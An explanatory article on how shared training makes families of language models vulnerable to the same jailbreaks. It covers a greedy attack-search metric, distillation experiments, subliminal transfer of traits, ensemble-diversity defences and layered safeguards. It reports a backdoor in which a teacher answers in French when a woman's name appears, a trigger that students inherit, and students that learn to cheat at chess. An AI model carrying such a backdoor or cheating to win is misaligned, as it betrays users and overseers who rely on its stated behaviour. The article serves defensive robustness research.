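systemic adversarial robustness = k / M

If no set of attacks breaks the chosen share, the score is 1.

Here are two pools of four models, each facing the same four attacks.

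| Attack | Models it breaks in pool A | Models it breaks in pool B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all four | only the first |
| 2 | none | only the second |
| 3 | none | only the third |
| 4 | none | only the fourth |

Every model in both pools fails on one attack in four, so the attack success rate against each model is 25%. But a single attack breaks every model in pool A, which scores 1/4, while it takes four attacks to break every model in pool B, which scores 1. Breaking half of each pool takes one attack for A and two for B.

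A single resistant model can also produce a high score. Suppose one attack breaks five models in a pool of six and no attack breaks the sixth. The pool scores 1, the same as if all six had different flaws. If further training weakens the sixth model so that a different attack breaks it, the score drops to 2/6, although the models share no more flaws than before.

### Why the estimate depends on the attack

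Nobody can list every possible attack on a language model, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate k with a greedy search:

1. Search for one attack that works on as many models in the pool as possible.
2. Set aside the models it breaks.
3. Search for a new attack on the remaining models, and repeat until the chosen share has fallen.
4. If a joint search breaks nothing, attack one remaining model alone, and give up on that model if this fails too.

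The resulting count is an upper limit on the number of attacks needed, since a smaller set may exist. Suppose each search finds an attack that breaks at least α times as many of the remaining models as the best possible attack would. Then the count for breaking τ models is at most 1 + ln(τ)/α times the true minimum. For a pool of six models, that is 2.8 times the minimum if every search finds the best attack (α = 1) and 4.6 times if α = 0.5.

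In practice α is unknown, because finding the best possible attack is generally computationally infeasible. A better attack could therefore lower any of the published counts. A count can also fall after training because the same attack happens to work better on the retrained models.

### Twenty digit classifiers at a time

The researchers first tried the measure on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They built three pools of 20 networks and altered images slightly to change the networks' answers.

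| Pool | What differs between its networks | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low diversity | starting weights | 98.0% |
| Medium diversity | also the training sample, image alterations and training settings | 98.3% |
| High diversity | also the architecture | 99.2% |

The high-diversity pool scored substantially higher than the other two with the smallest alterations and kept an advantage when the alterations grew. Different starting weights alone gave little protection. This matters for families such as gpt-oss, whose sizes start from separate random weights but otherwise have much in common.

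Next, a larger network labelled 240,000 new digit images, and all 20 networks in the high-diversity pool trained on its labels. The number of attacks needed to break 85% of the pool fell considerably, while the success rate against individual networks hardly changed. This is good evidence that a pool can become more uniform without its members becoming weaker. The evidence that the teacher caused the change is weaker, because the networks also all trained on the same new images. Training them on human labels for those images would help separate the two causes.

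### Two pools of language models

For the main experiments, the researchers used two pools of models. One had six models, five from Alibaba's Qwen series and one Llama, and the other had eight models from five developers. They trained both pools on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, then on reasoning attributed to Claude Opus. The table gives the mean number, across 100 harmful requests, of attacks needed to break every model.

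| Stage | Six models, attacks | Per model | Eight models, attacks | Per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.258 | 0.543 | 5.408 | 0.676 |
| After DeepSeek-R1 | 3.072 | 0.512 | 4.072 | 0.509 |
| After DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus | 1.728 | 0.288 | 3.824 | 0.478 |

The two teachers had very different effects on the two pools. DeepSeek-R1 reduced the count by 6% in the Qwen-dominated pool and by 25% in the mixed one. Claude Opus then reduced it by another 44% in the Qwen-dominated pool and 6% in the mixed one. The researchers don't know of a teacher that is consistently worse, and the order of training may matter as much as the teacher.

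Breaking half of the pool took an average of 1.2 attacks for the original six models and 2.0 for the original eight. By the end, both averages had fallen to between 1.0 and 1.4. Most of the attacks in the table were therefore used on the last few models, where a change in a model's individual resistance also has the largest effect on the score.

Training on a teacher's reasoning could have changed that resistance. Fine-tuning often weakens refusals, and the researchers counted a model as broken if it answered the plain request without any attack. To check this, they tracked ten small models during training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The score for breaking 85% of this pool fell by 15.0%, while average individual robustness fell by only 5.3% and began to fall later. This supports their view that the pool lost diversity as well as strength. But a small loss of individual resistance can also cause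 a large drop in the score, as in the example with the hard-to-break sixth model. Training each model on a different teacher would be a more convincing comparison. If the score fell just as much, a common teacher would not be the reason.

Before training on DeepSeek-R1, the Qwen-dominated pool needed 0.54 attacks per model and the mixed pool 0.68, but this difference may not be due to family. The six models in the Qwen-dominated pool were base models without safety training, while the eight in the mixed pool had already learned to follow instructions or reason. Base models should be easier to break whatever their family, though they may also ramble instead of answering, which the judge would not count as harmful. Pool size matters too, since the lowest possible score, reached when one attack breaks every model, is 1/6 for the first pool and 1/8 for the second. After training, the two scores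 were almost identical. Measuring the effect of family would require comparing single-family and multi-family pools of equal size, with models that are similarly hard to break individually.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait of its teacher from data that seem unrelated to that trait. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* describes a teacher that the researchers had made to "like" owls. The teacher continued sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers then named the owl as its favourite animal. Students trained on numbers from a teacher that gave malicious answers became more likely to give dangerous answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

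Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filtering had missed some meaningful references. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at telling which ones went with a trait.

In the original study, the effect depended on the teacher and student being very similar. According to IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, numbers generated by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano passed a trait to another copy of the same model but not to a Qwen2.5 model.

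A short calculation explains why starting weights matter. Suppose teacher and student begin with the same parameters, and fine-tuning has moved the teacher's by a small amount d. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, where the matrix J records how much each output depends on each parameter. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, the student's first step is ηJᵀJd, where η is the learning rate. The component of this step in the teacher's direction is proportional to

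d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²

This can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on number sequences moves the student closer to the teacher in general, or at worst neither closer nor further away, and the student can pick up the owl preference as well. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so its step isn't guaranteed to bring it closer to the teacher's preference.

### From one size to another

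In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested which similarities are necessary. They used small research models, mostly from the Pythia family, and gave each teacher a preference for an animal. Students trained on numbers their teacher generated, and control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The table shows how many students ended up with a stronger preference than every control, and the median increase among those students.

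| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, another family | 14% | 2.5 points |

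Chance can't explain any of these rows, so shared starting weights are not necessary, though they make the effect far stronger. The two Pythia sizes can't share starting weights because they have different numbers of parameters, and a trait passed between them about as weakly as between Pythia and OLMo. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's command of language, so ordinary training might transmit even less.

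Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, found a similar limit with a more complex trait. They trained a Qwen3.6 model to count letters, then trained student models on its answers to unrelated questions. A student that began as another copy of the same Qwen model improved from 27.3% to 59.8% on letter counting. A Nemotron student from Nvidia scored 9.5%, no better than before.

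More dangerous traits also passed between copies of one model. Dubiński and colleagues gave a teacher a backdoor that made it answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for other prompts. In a chess environment where a player could win only by cheating, students of a cheating teacher tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. These students mostly learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which transmit more than finished text does.

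Researchers still disagree about how reliably the effect occurs. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small addition to the weights instead of all of them. The preference also largely disappeared when they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, argue that LoRA isn't essential. In one of their tests, a student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time with the smallest LoRA addition and 3% of the time when they trained all the weights. Training all the weights also passed on the preference when they used far more data. Developers distil with far more data than these experiments used, so they can't rely on training all the weights to prevent the effect.

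Some models seem much less susceptible. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) found a strong effect in a Qwen model, a weaker one in a Gemma model and almost none in Mistral's Ministral 8B, although teacher and student were copies of the same model each time. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), teachers given a trait only through their prompt passed it on clearly in just one of four models.

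### What siblings can inherit

These results suggest that hidden signals in ordinary text are a minor risk for model sizes that a developer trains separately. Such signals are also unlikely to explain the results in the language-model pools, because neither DeepSeek-R1 nor Claude Opus shared starting weights with its students. Those students more probably picked up something visible, such as a shared way of reasoning about a harmful request before answering it.

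Distillation on probabilities is more worrying. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues had the student write text that mentioned no animals, while the teacher supplied its probabilities for every next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including between Pythia sizes and between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. In 13 pairs, the different model was a better teacher than a copy of the student. Much of this transfer was probably not strictly subliminal, since the teacher could raise the probability of "bear" at many points where the word never appeared. When the researchers left animal names out of a related version of this training, almost nothing passed from the 160M Pythia model to the 410M one.

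A developer who distils Gemma or Qwen models of different sizes this way can therefore pass on a teacher's leanings even after filtering the text. These would be easier to find than hidden patterns in numbers, because they appear directly in the teacher's probabilities. The experiments covered preferences for animals, trees and colours, so a tendency to comply with a certain jailbreak may transfer differently.

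Pruned families fall in between. The smaller Ministral 3 models, which Mistral pruned from their teacher, share much more with it than two separately trained Pythia sizes share with each other. It is not known whether enough of the original weights survive pruning for strong subliminal learning. The resistant Ministral 8B was an older model, so its result doesn't answer this question.

### Training models to fail differently

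Knight and Leveson's programmers worked separately and still made the same mistakes. Machine-learning researchers have since tried to train groups of models to differ. Most of this work concerns ensembles, groups of image classifiers that combine their answers.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) introduced ADP, a method that rewards the classifiers in an ensemble for disagreeing about the less likely answers. All of them should recognise a cat, but one might rank "dog" second and another "frog". *TRS* (2021) makes the classifiers' gradients point in different directions, so that a small change to a picture doesn't push all of them towards a mistake. It also makes each classifier's response smoother, as the survey of such methods in *Learning from Peers* (2025) explains.

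In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) altered pictures so that one classifier would detect features of the wrong object, then trained the other classifiers to label those pictures correctly. They repeated this for each classifier in turn, until every classifier had been trained on the others' weaknesses.

In a three-model DVERGE ensemble, only 3% to 6% of the attacks that broke one classifier also broke another. With ADP, which trains models to disagree about unlikely answers, 60% to 70% did. So models trained on the same data for the same task don't have to share their weaknesses, provided the training targets those weaknesses directly.

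All three methods had weaknesses that stronger attacks revealed. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) found that none of the individual classifiers in ADP, TRS or DVERGE ensembles was robust. When a system picked one of them at random for each picture, an attack designed for such systems did more damage than a standard one, and much more against TRS and DVERGE. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) had already tested ADP with attacks tailored to it, and Yang and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that such ensembles remain highly vulnerable. Their own ensembles also did badly against an attacker with full access.

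Other tests had similar results. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) concluded that combining several weak defences gave little more protection than using one of them. *CARE* (2024) tested ensembles on security data and found slight gains in some cases, but two of the attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time on all but one type of ensemble.

A low transfer rate would be more useful in a model family whose larger models are closed, because an attacker can't search for one attack on all the sizes at once. But DVERGE's results come from small image classifiers, and training a family of language models this way would cost far more.

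### Mixing safeguards around one model

A developer can also look for diversity in the safeguards instead of the models. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) added seven safeguards to Vicuna 7B, including a separate classifier, filters for odd text and probes that read the model's internal activity. They attacked each safeguard separately with 100 harmful requests.

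Two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model succeeded on many of the same requests, with a correlation of 0.620. The researchers could not distinguish the correlation for any of the 21 pairs of safeguards from this figure. Their test therefore did not show that any two safeguards fail differently, or that any two share a special weakness. Some requests were easier to get answered than others, which is Eckhardt and Lee's explanation again.

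The classifier reduced the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards had no clear effect. A different kind of attack got past the classifier 19% of the time, so its effectiveness depended on the attack used. The full stack of safeguards let more attacks through than expected from the separate measurements. In a test of false refusals, it was predicted to refuse 60% of harmless requests but refused 83%, a rate that would deter almost all users.

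### What diversity within a family would cost

The largest drawback is probably losing the savings from reuse. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. In a family with Ministral 3's sizes, the 14B, 8B and 3B models have 25 billion parameters in total, so training all three from scratch on as many tokens as the 24B parent would take about as much compute as training the parent again. If pruning and distillation cut the tokens to one fortieth, as they did for one 8B model in 2024, training the three would take less than 3% of the parent's training compute, plus the compute to run the teacher.

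Training the small model separately takes less extra compute when it is much smaller than the largest model, as with gpt-oss. But separate training with the same data and methods resembles the low-diversity pool of digit classifiers, so a developer might spend the extra compute and gain little diversity.

Changing more than the starting weights has drawbacks. If the small model's vocabulary differs from the teacher's, it can't learn the teacher's probability for every token. Tang and colleagues got around this by using only the tokens on which two vocabularies agree, which works best when the vocabularies are similar. A developer who changes the teacher has to find one as good, and a model from another company may bring that company's flaws. Using separate safety data for each size takes fewer resources, since it affects only the last stage of training, but the developer has to write, test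 and update several sets. Customers who switch between sizes may also find that the models refuse different things.

Training classifiers to differ from one another can also leave them less resistant to direct attacks. Yang and colleagues combined DVERGE with adversarial training, which trains each classifier to withstand attacks on itself. Compared with adversarial training alone, the combination was more accurate on ordinary pictures and better at resisting transferred attacks, but worse against strong direct attacks. They suggest that a network has limited capacity, so learning to be different leaves less room for robustness. DVERGE alone takes about as much computing as adversarial training. A developer with money for only one of them would probably do better to make the strongest model more resistant, because an attacker can always try that model directly.

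However, a family doesn't need diversity between every pair of sizes. If only the smallest model is open, the developer could build just that one differently and keep the savings for the rest. It could first check whether attacks made on its current small model work better on the large one than attacks made on another developer's open model. If they don't, building the small model differently would do little to stop attackers.
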